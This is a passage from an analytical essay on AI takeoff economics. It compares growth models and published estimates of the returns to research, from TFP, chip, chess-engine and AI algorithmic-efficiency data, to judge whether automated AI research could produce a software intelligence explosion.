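It is less obvious that X rises with A. In the economic model it does so automatically, because A raises the productivity of the whole economy. A better training algorithm raises an AI laboratory's budget only if it brings in revenue or persuades investors, which takes time and need not happen in proportion. With full automation there is the more direct route through AI researchers, whose effective number is A times the stock of chips. Putting that into the linear equation gives

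growth rate of A = η × stock of chips

If the stock of chips is fixed, the linear equation therefore puts AI exactly on the boundary between progress that fades and a software intelligence explosion.

The name "laboratory-equipment model" is rare in work on AI takeoff. Trammell and Korinek use it, but for models of creative destruction in which capital is the only input to research. They call that assumption unrealistic, and explain why economists can make it without predicting explosive growth. An innovator earns profits only until someone else overtakes her, so if innovations arrived ever faster, nobody would expect to recover the cost of making one. The incentive to do research limits growth in these models, so automating research might not speed up growth. Trammell and Korinek present their own model of automated research as semi-endogenous.

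It still belongs in the bottom row of the table, because the research input grows with output. The same reasoning applies to Tadepalli's model, in which better algorithms supply more AI labour, and to the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which better hardware and software both supply more of it. It also applies to forecasts with an investment loop, such as Epoch AI's GATE model, in which output funds further progress. The classification depends on the form of each model's equation, not its label. All of these models share the laboratory-equipment model's feedback loop, but they don't require r to be exactly one and instead leave the strength of returns to be estimated.

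### Hammond's objection to linear models

Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) criticises forecasts of this kind, specifically a 2021 report by Tom Davidson and a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Both consider whether AI could raise world economic growth to 30 per cent a year. Hammond reads them as versions of the AK model, in which output is a constant times the stock of capital. In the usual production function, output is proportional to capital raised to a power α (alpha) multiplied by labour raised to the power 1 − α. If AI can replace all human labour, production requires only capital, so α is effectively one.

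Hammond objects that this result depends on a knife-edge condition. If alpha is slightly below one, diminishing returns eventually stop growth, and if it is slightly above one, output becomes infinite in finite time. The objection applies equally to the linear laboratory-equipment model, which Acemoglu and Groth both describe as mathematically an AK model with the stock of designs in place of capital. Groth says the model's constant growth depends on its own "hidden" knife-edge condition.

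This criticism is right that growth would not stay exactly constant, but it has less force over a finite period. If lambda is 0.9 instead of one in the laboratory-equipment model and the population is constant, growth halves only after technology has improved about a thousandfold. For an economy initially growing at 2 per cent, that takes five hundred years. In AI, a thousandfold improvement might take a decade or two, so the slowdown could come much sooner.

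As a criticism of explosive growth, the objection mostly fails, because explosive growth does not require a knife-edge. Trammell and Korinek show this with a model in which better technology and more capital reinforce each other. If alpha is below one and technology is fixed, capital accumulation does run out of steam. But when technology improves, output rises, and the extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again. In the end capital grows 1 ÷ (1 − α) times as fast as technology. If capital also does the research, technology grows hyperbolically whenever

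r ÷ (1 − α) > 1

or, equivalently, whenever alpha is greater than 1 − r. Only exponential growth needs exact equality. This condition reproduces a figure that Hammond quotes from Erdil and Besiroglu, who find hyperbolic growth for values of alpha as low as 0.68. They take an r of 0.32 from earlier research on the US economy, and 1 − 0.32 is 0.68. Trammell and Korinek suggest that full automation would raise capital's share of income from about 33 per cent to 95, with natural resources taking the rest. An alpha of 0.95 is a long way above 0.68.

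Hammond has a better argument against treating r as a constant. He expects r to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough, and sees no good reason to assume that returns measured today will hold far outside past experience. With an alpha of 0.95, growth would stop being explosive only if r fell below 0.05, but the equation allows that. Trammell and Korinek accept that if the pool of possible technologies is finite, beta must eventually rise without bound and progress must stop. Hammond thinks AI could speed up growth quite dramatically for a while, though he struggles to imagine a sustained 30 per cent a year. Some of his other arguments, such as that people can consume only so much, concern GDP and have little bearing on how fast algorithms improve.

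## Testing the two models on a century of economic research

Romer's model and the linear laboratory-equipment model both predict that a larger research effort makes technology grow permanently faster. Jones compared this prediction with the historical record in his 1995 paper, and economists have since repeated the test with better data. The test is whether beta is zero, in which case growth should rise whenever research effort does.

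Technology has no natural unit, so economists infer its growth from the growth of output. They subtract what extra workers and equipment can account for and call the remainder growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP). Jones finds that TFP growth in the United States has been stable or declining since the 1930s, while research effort has risen many times over. This suggests that beta is above zero, though how far above depends largely on how one measures research effort.

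### Research effort since the 1930s

The best-known version of the test comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They calculate an "effective number of researchers" by dividing US investment in intellectual property products, a national accounts category that includes research and development, by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. If a country spends $100 billion on research and the average graduate earns $100,000, it has a million effective researchers, however many people work in its laboratories.

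US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, according to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024), which re-examines Bloom et al.'s result. With a beta of zero and a lambda of one, that increase would have raised growth from 2 to 46 per cent a year. Bloom et al. conclude that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth where it is, a conclusion Guzey, Rischel and colleagues quote in their critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*.

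Economy-wide figures can mislead if research has spread over more and more products, so Bloom and colleagues also follow individual technologies. In their most famous case, the computer chip, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Effort therefore grew by about 6.7 per cent a year. Dividing 35 by 6.7 gives an r of about 5, or a beta of about 0.2 if lambda is one.

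For corn and soybeans, by contrast, Jones reports a beta of around 6 or 7, which makes r about 0.15. The same method thus gives values of r that differ by a factor of more than thirty, so the economy-wide average of about one third is a poor guide to any particular technology, including AI.

Guzey and colleagues object that the conclusion depends on how an idea is defined. If each chip idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, each researcher had become about 64,000 times *more* productive by 2014, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster than in 1971. They also find the paper inconsistent, since crop yields and life expectancy both rose along roughly straight lines, but the paper measures growth in crop yields in percentages and growth in life expectancy in years.

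The objection is right about the title, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be more accurate. It matters less for forecasters, because they want to predict percentage growth, and a beta of 0.2 already implies that absolute gains get easier while percentage gains get harder. But it means that the medical cases are not comparable with the others. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical researchers became 1.9 times less productive if one measures life expectancy in percentages, and 1.2 times more productive if one assumes that it rises with the logarithm of the number of ideas.

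### Why dividing by a wage suits both models

For the economy as a whole, dividing research spending by the wage is a suitable way to test both models, even the one in which research uses equipment. In the linear laboratory-equipment model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to X ÷ A, where X is research spending and A is the level of technology. Wages in that model rise in proportion to A, so dividing spending by the wage gives the same series, up to a constant factor, as dividing it by A.

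Dividing research spending by the price of goods would give the wrong answer. If an economy follows the linear laboratory-equipment model, grows at 2 per cent a year and always spends the same share of its output on research, its real research spending quadruples in seventy years while its growth rate stays the same. Anyone who put real spending into Romer's equation would wrongly conclude that ideas had become harder to find. Spending divided by wages stays flat over the same period, which is consistent with the constant growth rate.

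The 23-fold rise is therefore evidence against both linear models. If research uses economic output as its input, the US record implies that the extra output has not been enough to offset the extra difficulty of research.

The measure is less reliable for a single field, where equipment prices and wages can diverge. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on staff and half on equipment. Its budget quadruples, wages double and the price of equipment halves. Dividing the budget by the wage gives twice the research effort, but the laboratory has twice the staff and eight times the equipment. If equipment matters, effort has grown much faster than the measure indicates, and the true r is lower than the estimate. Any field that relies on computing has this problem, because computing has become much cheaper relative to wages.

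### How much research has to grow to refute a linear model

The test is stronger the more research effort has grown. If the number of researchers had grown by 1 per cent a year for fifty years, it would have risen by a factor of 1.65, and Romer's model would predict that economic growth rose from, say, 2 per cent a year to 3.3 per cent. That prediction would be hard to reject. Jones attributes about half of the 2 per cent annual growth in US income per person since 1950 to education, more people in work and better allocation of workers, but he calls this calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and errors in it could hide much of the predicted acceleration. For a twentyfold rise in researchers, the model would predict growth of 40 per cent a year, which no plausible error could hide.

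The table shows how much the results depend on this number. In every row, technology actually grows at a steady 2 per cent a year for fifty years, and lambda is one.

| Yearly growth of research labour | Increase over 50 years | Final growth rate in Romer's model | r in the semi-endogenous model | Eventual gain in technology from 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.65-fold | 3.3% | 2 | 1,000,000-fold |
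| 2% | 2.7-fold | 5.4% | 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 4% | 7.4-fold | 15% | 0.5 | 32-fold |
| 6% | 20-fold | 40% | 0.33 | 10-fold |

The top row applies to a forecaster who assumes that research labour grew at about 1 per cent a year, like the workforce as a whole. She could not reject Romer's model, and even if she adopted the semi-endogenous model, she would expect enormous gains from automated research. If she instead assumed that research labour grew at 6 per cent a year, with the same record of progress, she would expect a tenfold gain.

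Published estimates of the growth in research effort are mostly between 3 and 5 per cent a year. The 23-fold rise since the 1930s equals growth of about 4.5 per cent a year over seventy years. Ekerdt and Wu count US researchers directly and find a sixfold rise between 1960 and 2017, or about 3 per cent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which forecasts how AI will affect technological progress, puts the growth of global research effort at less than 5 per cent a year.

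All of these figures could be wrong in ways that affect the comparison. Ekerdt and Wu mention that non-manufacturing firms report only 30 per cent of US research and development, and that Walmart reports none despite its rapid growth. Jones suspects that official figures generally undercount research, since the work of starting a new firm is arguably research too. An undercount doesn't distort the growth rate if the missing part grows as fast as the rest. But suppose that in 1960 there were five uncounted innovators for every official researcher, and that their number has not changed since. A sixfold rise in official researchers would then be only a 1.8-fold rise in the total, and the linear model would be nearly back in the top row. Counting foreign researchers whose ideas reach the US would have the opposite effect if their numbers have grown faster than American ones.

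A beta of zero could also fit the record if lambda were very low. If lambda were 0.1, a 23-fold rise in researchers would speed up growth by only 37 per cent. The record rules out a beta of zero combined with a lambda anywhere near one. But a lambda as low as 0.1 would also limit any burst of progress from automation, because a thousand times as many researchers would only double the growth rate.

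### Correcting for researchers' ability

A sixfold increase in researchers need not mean six times as much research. Ekerdt and Wu argue that researchers in 1960 were on average more able than those who started later, when far more people went to college.

They define a researcher as someone in a scientific, engineering or related occupation whose main work is research or development. They use a US survey of college graduates, which records this directly, to estimate the number of researchers in census data back to 1960. Researchers rose from 0.6 per cent of the labour force to 1.4 per cent by 2017. They then infer ability from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average. Earnings also became more unequal among graduates as college expanded, as one would expect if colleges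 were admitting less able students.

In their model, researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent, mainly because college expanded. The share of graduates who went into research fell, which raised average ability slightly. A later abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data to 2021, similarly reports that ability fell by half, and that research productivity therefore declined half as much as earlier work had found.

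Ekerdt and Wu's data give a beta of 1.8, or an r of 0.56, before the correction. The correction makes the model's predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high. Since that rate is proportional to r, r rises to about 1.03.

Romer's model still fails after allowing for lower ability. Six times as many researchers with half the ability would do three times as much research, which the model predicts would triple growth, and growth has not tripled. But the allowance matters a great deal for automation. If output rather than people becomes the input to research and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by about 1.3 per cent a year in the long run when r is 0.56, whereas growth accelerates without limit when r is just above one.

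The corrected figure also seems the more relevant one for AI. Ekerdt and Wu call the fall in ability transitional, because it stops once the share of people in research stops rising. Copies of an AI model don't get less able as their number grows, so a forecast for them should not include a decline that came from recruiting less able people. (They may still duplicate each other's work, but lambda covers that.)

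Ekerdt and Wu show that dividing research spending by the average wage doesn't correct for changes in researchers' ability, even though less able people earn less. Suppose research needs 100 units of ability, each of which costs a dollar. At first 100 people supply one unit each, so spending is $100 and the average wage is $1. Later 200 people supply half a unit each. Spending is still $100, but the average wage has fallen to 50 cents, so dividing spending by the wage gives 200 effective researchers, although the total amount of ability has not changed. The correct divisor is the price of a unit of ability, which nobody observes directly.

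It is harder to judge how far to trust the 49 per cent estimate. It assumes that ability follows a particular statistical distribution, and the data on people changing jobs cover only recent decades, so the earlier part of the decline is extrapolated from the spread of earnings. An appendix that Ekerdt and Wu updated in July 2026 provides some independent support. Scientists and engineers in a survey of young Americans that began in 1997 scored lower on an aptitude test than those in a similar survey from 1979, with no such shift among other workers. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also got about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, comparing patents from the same year. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the patent result could reflect inexperience, particularly if newcomers now have more to learn before they can contribute.

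Earlier estimates vary even more widely. Those that Ekerdt and Wu list imply a beta from 0.12, in a study of the population expulsions in post-war Germany, to 20, the upper end of a range in Jones's 2002 paper. With a lambda of one, r could then be anywhere between 0.05 and 8. Several estimates for the US economy cluster around an r of 0.3 to 0.4, but Ekerdt and Wu's criticism applies to them, since these estimates attribute the whole fall in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find.

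### More products instead of harder ideas

Another possible explanation for steady growth despite rising research is that each idea is as easy to find as ever, but researchers are working on more and more different things. The product-variety models of the late 1990s assume this. Jones criticised them for requiring the number of products to grow exactly in step with the population. Philip Trammell explains their mechanism in *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*.

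In these models, innovation either makes an existing product cheaper to produce or adds a new one. As in Romer's model, a constant number of researchers makes the efficiency of producing each product grow exponentially. An innovator needs a monopoly to recover the cost of an invention, so when the population grows, the additional innovators create their own products instead of working on existing ones, and research per product stays the same. People value variety, so a larger population is richer because it has more products. If the population keeps growing, the new products add a constant amount to the growth rate.

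Bloom and colleagues did their case studies partly to test whether ideas within a product line get harder to find. If they do not, steady progress in that line should not need more researchers. Steady progress in chips needed 18 times as many, and Jones thinks such findings raise questions about the whole class of models.

Trammell doesn't think the case studies settled the question, and cites a 2025 reply by Aghion and co-authors. Individual products may well run out of room for improvement, but entrepreneurs can then replace them with new products that have plenty of room, while the total number of products remains proportional to the population. In that case, a study that follows one product for decades will show sharply diminishing returns even if the economy as a whole has none. Guzey and colleagues similarly argue that economists a century or two ago would have had to study mechanical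 gears, relays or vacuum tubes, and could not have known that the transistor would replace them.

The reply works better for some periods than others. Even if the number of products keeps pace with the population, that alone cannot explain constant growth, because the share of people in research has also risen. In Ekerdt and Wu's data, that share rose 2.3-fold between 1960 and 2017, so research per product would have risen by the same factor. But if the average researcher's ability halved, the effective increase was only about a fifth, and a linear model would predict growth of 2.4 per cent, up from 2 per cent. Together, the growing number of products and the fall in average ability come close to reconciling a beta of zero with the record since 1960.

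Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If the labour force grew by 1 per cent a year, it only roughly doubled over seventy years. Researchers' ability would have had to fall by more than 90 per cent to account for the difference. Either the number of products grew much faster than the population, or ideas got harder to find.

Trammell also mentions two explanations that don't require ideas to get harder to find or the number of products to grow. In a 2007 paper by Dinopoulos and Syropoulos, rent-seeking offsets the extra research capacity. Patrick Collison has suggested that red tape and changes in culture have made researchers less productive. If either were the main cause and AI researchers could avoid it, automation might do more than the semi-endogenous model predicts.

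### The absurd gains from having fewer products

Trammell himself objects that nearly all product-variety models imply an absurdly good policy that nobody has tried. If growth depends on the number of researchers per product, a country could double its growth rate by halving its number of products and moving the freed researchers to the remaining ones.

Suppose growth is 2 per cent a year, and that losing half of all products makes people 20 per cent worse off. Halving the range of products would then raise growth to 4 per cent. After about eleven years people would be as well off as they would have been with the full range, and after a century they would be more than five times better off. Halving the range again would double growth again. The model treats the range of products as a continuum that can shrink towards zero, and lets researchers switch products instantly. A country that shrank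 its range fast enough could therefore produce infinite output in as short a time as it liked.

Real researchers can't switch instantly, and nobody can make half a product. But Trammell argues that a standard model of this kind still implies huge gains from concentrating research on fewer products and subsidising it. Any country, or even a single firm or philanthropic organisation, could have done that at any time. The implication comes from the assumption that people can make up for missing variety with large enough quantities of the remaining goods, and that assumption is hard to remove from the models.

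The objection applies even to models that avoid Jones's. Trammell thinks that Peretto's 2018 model removes the need for an exact balance between products and population but makes the excess of products worse. Davidson had already noticed that, under most parameter values, growth in that model would be hyperbolic if the range of products and total research were both fixed. Trammell finds that the gains from quickly shrinking the range are unlimited under all parameter values.

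Only the earliest of these models, which Young published in 1998, avoids the problem, because in it concentrating researchers on a few products achieves very little. A product needs a fixed amount of research before it improves at all, and beyond that its rate of improvement rises roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers working on it. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would raise the rate by little more than a third (using natural logarithms and ignoring the fixed amount).

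The semi-endogenous model implies hyperbolic growth once the automation of production and research passes some threshold, while Young's version implies slower growth. In the extreme case of Young's version, there is a ceiling on how fast anyone can improve a given product. Trammell finds this reasonable, since perhaps no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. With full automation, robots would still build more robots, and they would get better at it at the maximum rate. If that rate were 5 per cent a year, the economy's growth rate would double about every 14 years. The growth rate would rise without bound, but output would be finite on every date.

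The alternative is to accept the absurd gains as real. The economy would then have wasted most of its research on trivially different products. AI researchers could bring extremely fast growth simply by coordinating well enough to concentrate on a few products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible, and it is hard to see why nobody would have concentrated research this way already.

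The two versions' predictions differ even more for a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Under a ceiling, algorithmic efficiency can grow no faster than exponentially, however many AI researchers there are. If beta is zero and extra researchers do help, efficiency grows hyperbolically, because each improvement adds researchers and further improvements don't get harder to find.

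AI forecasters have nonetheless used the semi-endogenous model almost exclusively. Trammell, who has done so himself, worries that this is partly an accident, for example because Jones, the model's main proponent, has long been interested in AI. Trammell's best guess is that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity.

### How much growth comes from research at all

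The economy-wide test treats TFP growth as the result of research. Epoch AI calls this an unsupported assumption and estimates that research and development explains only about 20 per cent of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988.

The estimate starts from labour productivity growth of about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Around half of that came from *capital deepening* (more equipment per worker), and 0.8 percentage points came from TFP. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of TFP growth to privately funded research. Only around a quarter of research funding is public, but a 2023 paper by Fieldhouse and Mertens attributes a quarter of TFP growth to it, or another 0.2 points. Together, private and public research contribute 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth and a fifth of labour productivity growth. Epoch AI attributes much of the rest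 to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

If research causes only half of TFP growth, r is half the test's estimate. If the same share held for the whole period since 1960, Ekerdt and Wu's corrected figure would fall from 1.03 to about 0.5, well below the level needed for explosive growth.

The estimate also weakens the case against a beta of zero, because TFP growth could stay steady even if the part caused by research changed a lot. Suppose TFP always grew by 0.8 per cent a year, but research's contribution rose from 0.02 points in the 1930s to 0.4 now, while the contribution of everything else fell from 0.78 to 0.4. Growth from research would then have risen twentyfold, in line with research effort, as a linear model predicts. It would be quite a coincidence for the other sources of growth to have declined by just as much as research gained, but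 the TFP figures alone can't exclude it.

The figure of one fifth probably understates the contribution of research. Firms give their workers more equipment partly because better technology makes the equipment worth buying. Jones therefore measures equipment relative to output. That ratio has hardly changed, so he attributes the additional equipment to whatever raised output. If capital receives a third of all income, TFP growth of 0.4 points eventually adds 0.6 points to labour productivity growth, nearly a third of the total.

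In Jones's accounting, new ideas contribute 1 percentage point of the 2 per cent annual growth in income per person since 1950. He calculates this contribution as a remainder, so it includes any gains from management and learning that he has not subtracted. This single figure also can't determine both the returns to research, r, and the growth of research effort. Jones assumes an r of one third, which implies that effort grew by 3 per cent a year. An r of one half with effort growing by 2 per cent a year would fit equally well.

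Progress is easier to attribute to research when it is measured for a single technology. Rising school attendance and better matching of workers to jobs, for example, are implausible explanations for a doubling of transistor density. Algorithmic efficiency is a similarly narrow measure, so using it removes one source of error from the estimate of r, but estimating r still requires finding the growth of the research input.

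## Estimating the returns to AI research from headcount, compute and algorithmic progress

Forecasters can estimate r for AI research by dividing the growth rate of a measure of progress, usually algorithmic efficiency, by the growth rate of an input, such as the staff of the leading laboratories or the computing power they use. Forecasters then have to check whether both grew steadily enough for the ratio to equal r.

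AI grows so fast that even the division needs care. Suppose efficiency triples every year while staff doubles. Dividing 3 by 2 gives 1.5, but over two years the same record is a ninefold gain in efficiency from a fourfold rise in staff, and 9 divided by 4 gives 2.25. Counting doublings avoids the problem. Efficiency that triples every year doubles 1.58 times a year and staff doubles once, so r is 1.58 over any period. (Dividing the natural logarithms of the yearly factors gives the same answer.)

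### How fast algorithms improve

Many estimates for language models concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues base their calculations on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. For the whole process of building a model, they also list a 2025 estimate of 3.5 times a year and a 2026 estimate of 10 times a year. The higher figures could reflect faster progress, wider coverage or both. They could also be wrong, because outsiders' estimates of the compute used in models since 2024 are uncertain.

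The full range of published estimates is much wider. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 literature review, finds values from about 1.1 to 300 times a year for pre-training, and gives "several times per year" instead of a single number. If laboratory staff doubled every year, r would be 0.14 at the bottom of that range and 8.2 at the top.

Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who put progress in pre-training at 1.5 times a year for small training runs and 2.5 times for the largest ones. If staff doubles every year, r is 0.58 at small scale, which is too low for a software intelligence explosion, and 1.3 at large scale, which is high enough.

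Researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency the way economists infer total factor productivity, by attributing to it whatever improvement the growth of training compute can't explain. The calculation assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative, in which algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. Suppose that training compute stays at 10 while the quality of algorithms rises from 10 to 1,000. By the usual calculation, effective compute has risen a hundredfold, but in the extreme case nothing improves until the laboratory gets more chips. In that case, a forecaster who measured efficiency while compute was growing would badly overestimate progress on a fixed stock of chips.

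Cunningham and colleagues also give another possible explanation for Gundlach's finding. Laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed amount. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers might start looking for such algorithms and find many. The record so far can't show which explanation is right, because compute has never stopped growing.

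### Staff, chips and spending

The figures for research input cover only a few years. Total staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI data cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Whitfill and Wu report the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. Both figures include all employees, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how many of them do research.

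For compute, the best available series is the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips, which grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. This is a rough substitute for the compute that researchers use, since many of those chips serve customers. Another estimate in the same collection is that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If that division stays the same, experimental compute grows as fast as total research compute, but the estimate covers only one year.

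Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers and compute by averaging their growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. If a laboratory minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage rise in research effort from one per cent more of that input. A 2024 estimate puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of developing a model. Suppose that compute accounts for the other two thirds, and that each year the number of researchers doubles and compute grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows about 2.8-fold a year.

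There is no published spending series for inference compute used in research. The closest substitute is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent, but the statement doesn't include its final level. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would hardly matter yet, whereas a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent would have transformed how the company does research.

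Even a modest share of research spending would affect the estimate of r. Suppose that other research inputs triple every year and that coding inference averaged 5 per cent of research spending over those six months. Its hundredfold growth would make total research input grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year instead of 3. If efficiency still tripled every year, r would fall from 1 to 0.73. That estimate would be misleading, however, because progress takes time to respond to such a sudden rise in research effort.

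### What these figures imply for r

In the first four rows of the table, efficiency triples every year. The last row repeats one case with efficiency rising tenfold.

| Assumed growth of research input | Doublings of input per year | r | Extra input for each doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour grows by 20 per cent a year | 0.26 | 6.0 | 12% |
| Labour doubles every year | 1 | 1.6 | 55% |
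| Labour triples every year | 1.58 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Compute grows 3.3-fold every year | 1.72 | 0.92 | 112% |
| Labour doubles, efficiency rises tenfold | 1 | 3.3 | 23% |

With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if r is above one, meaning the figure in the last column is below 100 per cent. Published estimates of staff growth range from a doubling, which puts r well above one, to a tripling, which puts it at exactly one. Cunningham and colleagues use an r of one in their calibration.

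If chips are the input that matters, however, as in the compute row, the number of AI researchers in such a forecast can double without adding to research input, because better algorithms don't make more chips. Better algorithms might still help by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

An error in measuring labour growth changes r most when labour grows slowly. If labour grows 30 per cent a year instead of 20, r falls from 6.0 to 4.2, but if it grows 3.1-fold a year instead of 3-fold, r falls only from 1 to 0.97. A forecaster who believes that research labour grew slowly therefore needs very accurate measurements of its growth, which the available data don't provide.

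### When research labour grows slowly

The 20 per cent in the table is hypothetical and far below the growth rate of laboratory staff. But someone might defend it by arguing that a small, slowly growing group of exceptional researchers makes most of the discoveries. The same record of progress would then be consistent with two opposite conclusions.

One interpretation of an estimated r of 6 is that returns to research labour are enormous, so a million AI researchers would set off a dramatic acceleration. Taken literally, the estimate implies that a thousandfold increase in researchers would eventually make algorithms about a billion billion times as efficient. That seems a good reason to doubt either the estimate or the assumption that r stays constant.

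The other conclusion is that something other than labour drove most of the progress. If compute has two thirds of the weight in research input and grows 3.3-fold a year while labour grows by 20 per cent, research input grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and r is 1.3 rather than 6. If labour doubled each year, r would be 1.07, and if it tripled, 0.95. The assumed growth of labour therefore still affects r, but much less than when labour is the only input.

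*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimated the idea production function for deep learning in two computer vision tasks, and found that deep learning research depended more heavily on capital, such as computing equipment, than ordinary research does. Two vision tasks from some years ago are a narrow basis for conclusions about language models. Still, laboratories spend a lot on compute for experiments, and they presumably wouldn't if researchers could make the same progress without it.

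The two readings lead to very different forecasts of AI progress when the stock of chips is fixed. If researchers drove the progress, adding AI researchers is enough to speed it up. If chips drove it, the AI researchers may have many ideas but too little compute to test them. How far they could make up for the shortage depends on how easily labour can replace compute.

### Estimates from other kinds of software

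The main earlier estimates of r for software come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which fitted Jones's equation to computer chess and four other fields. None of these fields is language modelling, but forecasters have relied heavily on the estimates because they had nothing better.

Their best data are for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They convert its playing strength into efficiency by asking how much faster an older version would have to run to play as well as a newer one. Their research input is the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes to the program. This is closer to experimental compute than to a count of researchers.

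The estimate uses about 255 measurements of efficiency and maximum likelihood, which finds the values of lambda and beta that make the actual record most likely. The equation includes random variation, and also occasional large jumps because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. The best fit is a lambda of 0.39 and a beta of 0.48, so r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate of r is below one, but not by enough to rule out a true value of one.

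Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55 per cent a year) by that of tests (23 per cent) gives an r of about 2.4, nearly three times the better estimate. This method assumes that efficiency was growing at a steady rate, but if the fitted values of lambda and beta are right, Stockfish was far from such a balanced path. Extra tests were adding about 9 per cent a year to the pace of progress (0.39 times 23), while the increasing difficulty of finding improvements was subtracting about 26 per cent (0.48 times 55), so progress would have tended to slow by roughly a sixth every year.

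Erdil and colleagues had much less information about the other four fields. They knew only the average growth rate of efficiency and the number of published authors in each field, which they took from OpenAlex, a database of research publications. They therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it to those that fit the data. Before they added any data, their 90 per cent interval for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5.

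| Field | Growth of efficiency | Best estimate of r | 90 per cent interval | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 55 per cent a year | 0.83 | standard error of 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | doubles every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubles every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | doubles every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
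| Linear programming | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and its figure measures how much experience the system needs, not how much compute. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, such as scheduling deliveries.

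The estimates of r in the table depend heavily on how fast research labour grew. Efficiency improved more than two and a half times as fast in computer vision as in SAT solvers, yet r is less than half as large for computer vision. The simple ratios imply that the number of authors grew by about 90 per cent a year in computer vision and only about 9 per cent in SAT solving. The highest r in the table therefore comes from a field with moderate progress and a slowly growing number of authors, where overlooking another source of progress would distort the estimate most.

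The SAT figure is also weak because it infers algorithmic progress from hardware progress. The study behind it reported that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined that with the two-year doubling of Moore's law, assuming that algorithms and hardware had advanced equally fast.

The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because they assume that the equation is right and that the number of paper authors is the right measure of research input. Erdil and colleagues warn that they cannot test either assumption with a single observation per field. They still prefer their method to the simple ratio, which makes the same assumptions and also requires steady growth. Later estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which include language models, have the same problem. They put a lot of probability on values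 of r above one, but their ranges also include values below one.

Other forecasts use these estimates. Epoch AI's automation model, described in *GATE* (2025), has a default r of 1.25 for software, based on Erdil and colleagues. But its research input is spending in dollars, while the original estimates used authors and chess tests, and an r measured for one input need not hold for another. GATE's range for how quickly software improvements get harder to find spans roughly a factor of ten, which is more than wide enough for r to be above or below one.

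### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare the rate of software progress with growth in the number of human researchers in the field. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above one. Much of their work goes into deciding what rate of progress to use.

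Estimates of how quickly AI algorithms become more efficient vary considerably. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI put the doubling time for the same field at 9 months. OpenAI's rougher estimates for games were 4 months for Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 14 months.

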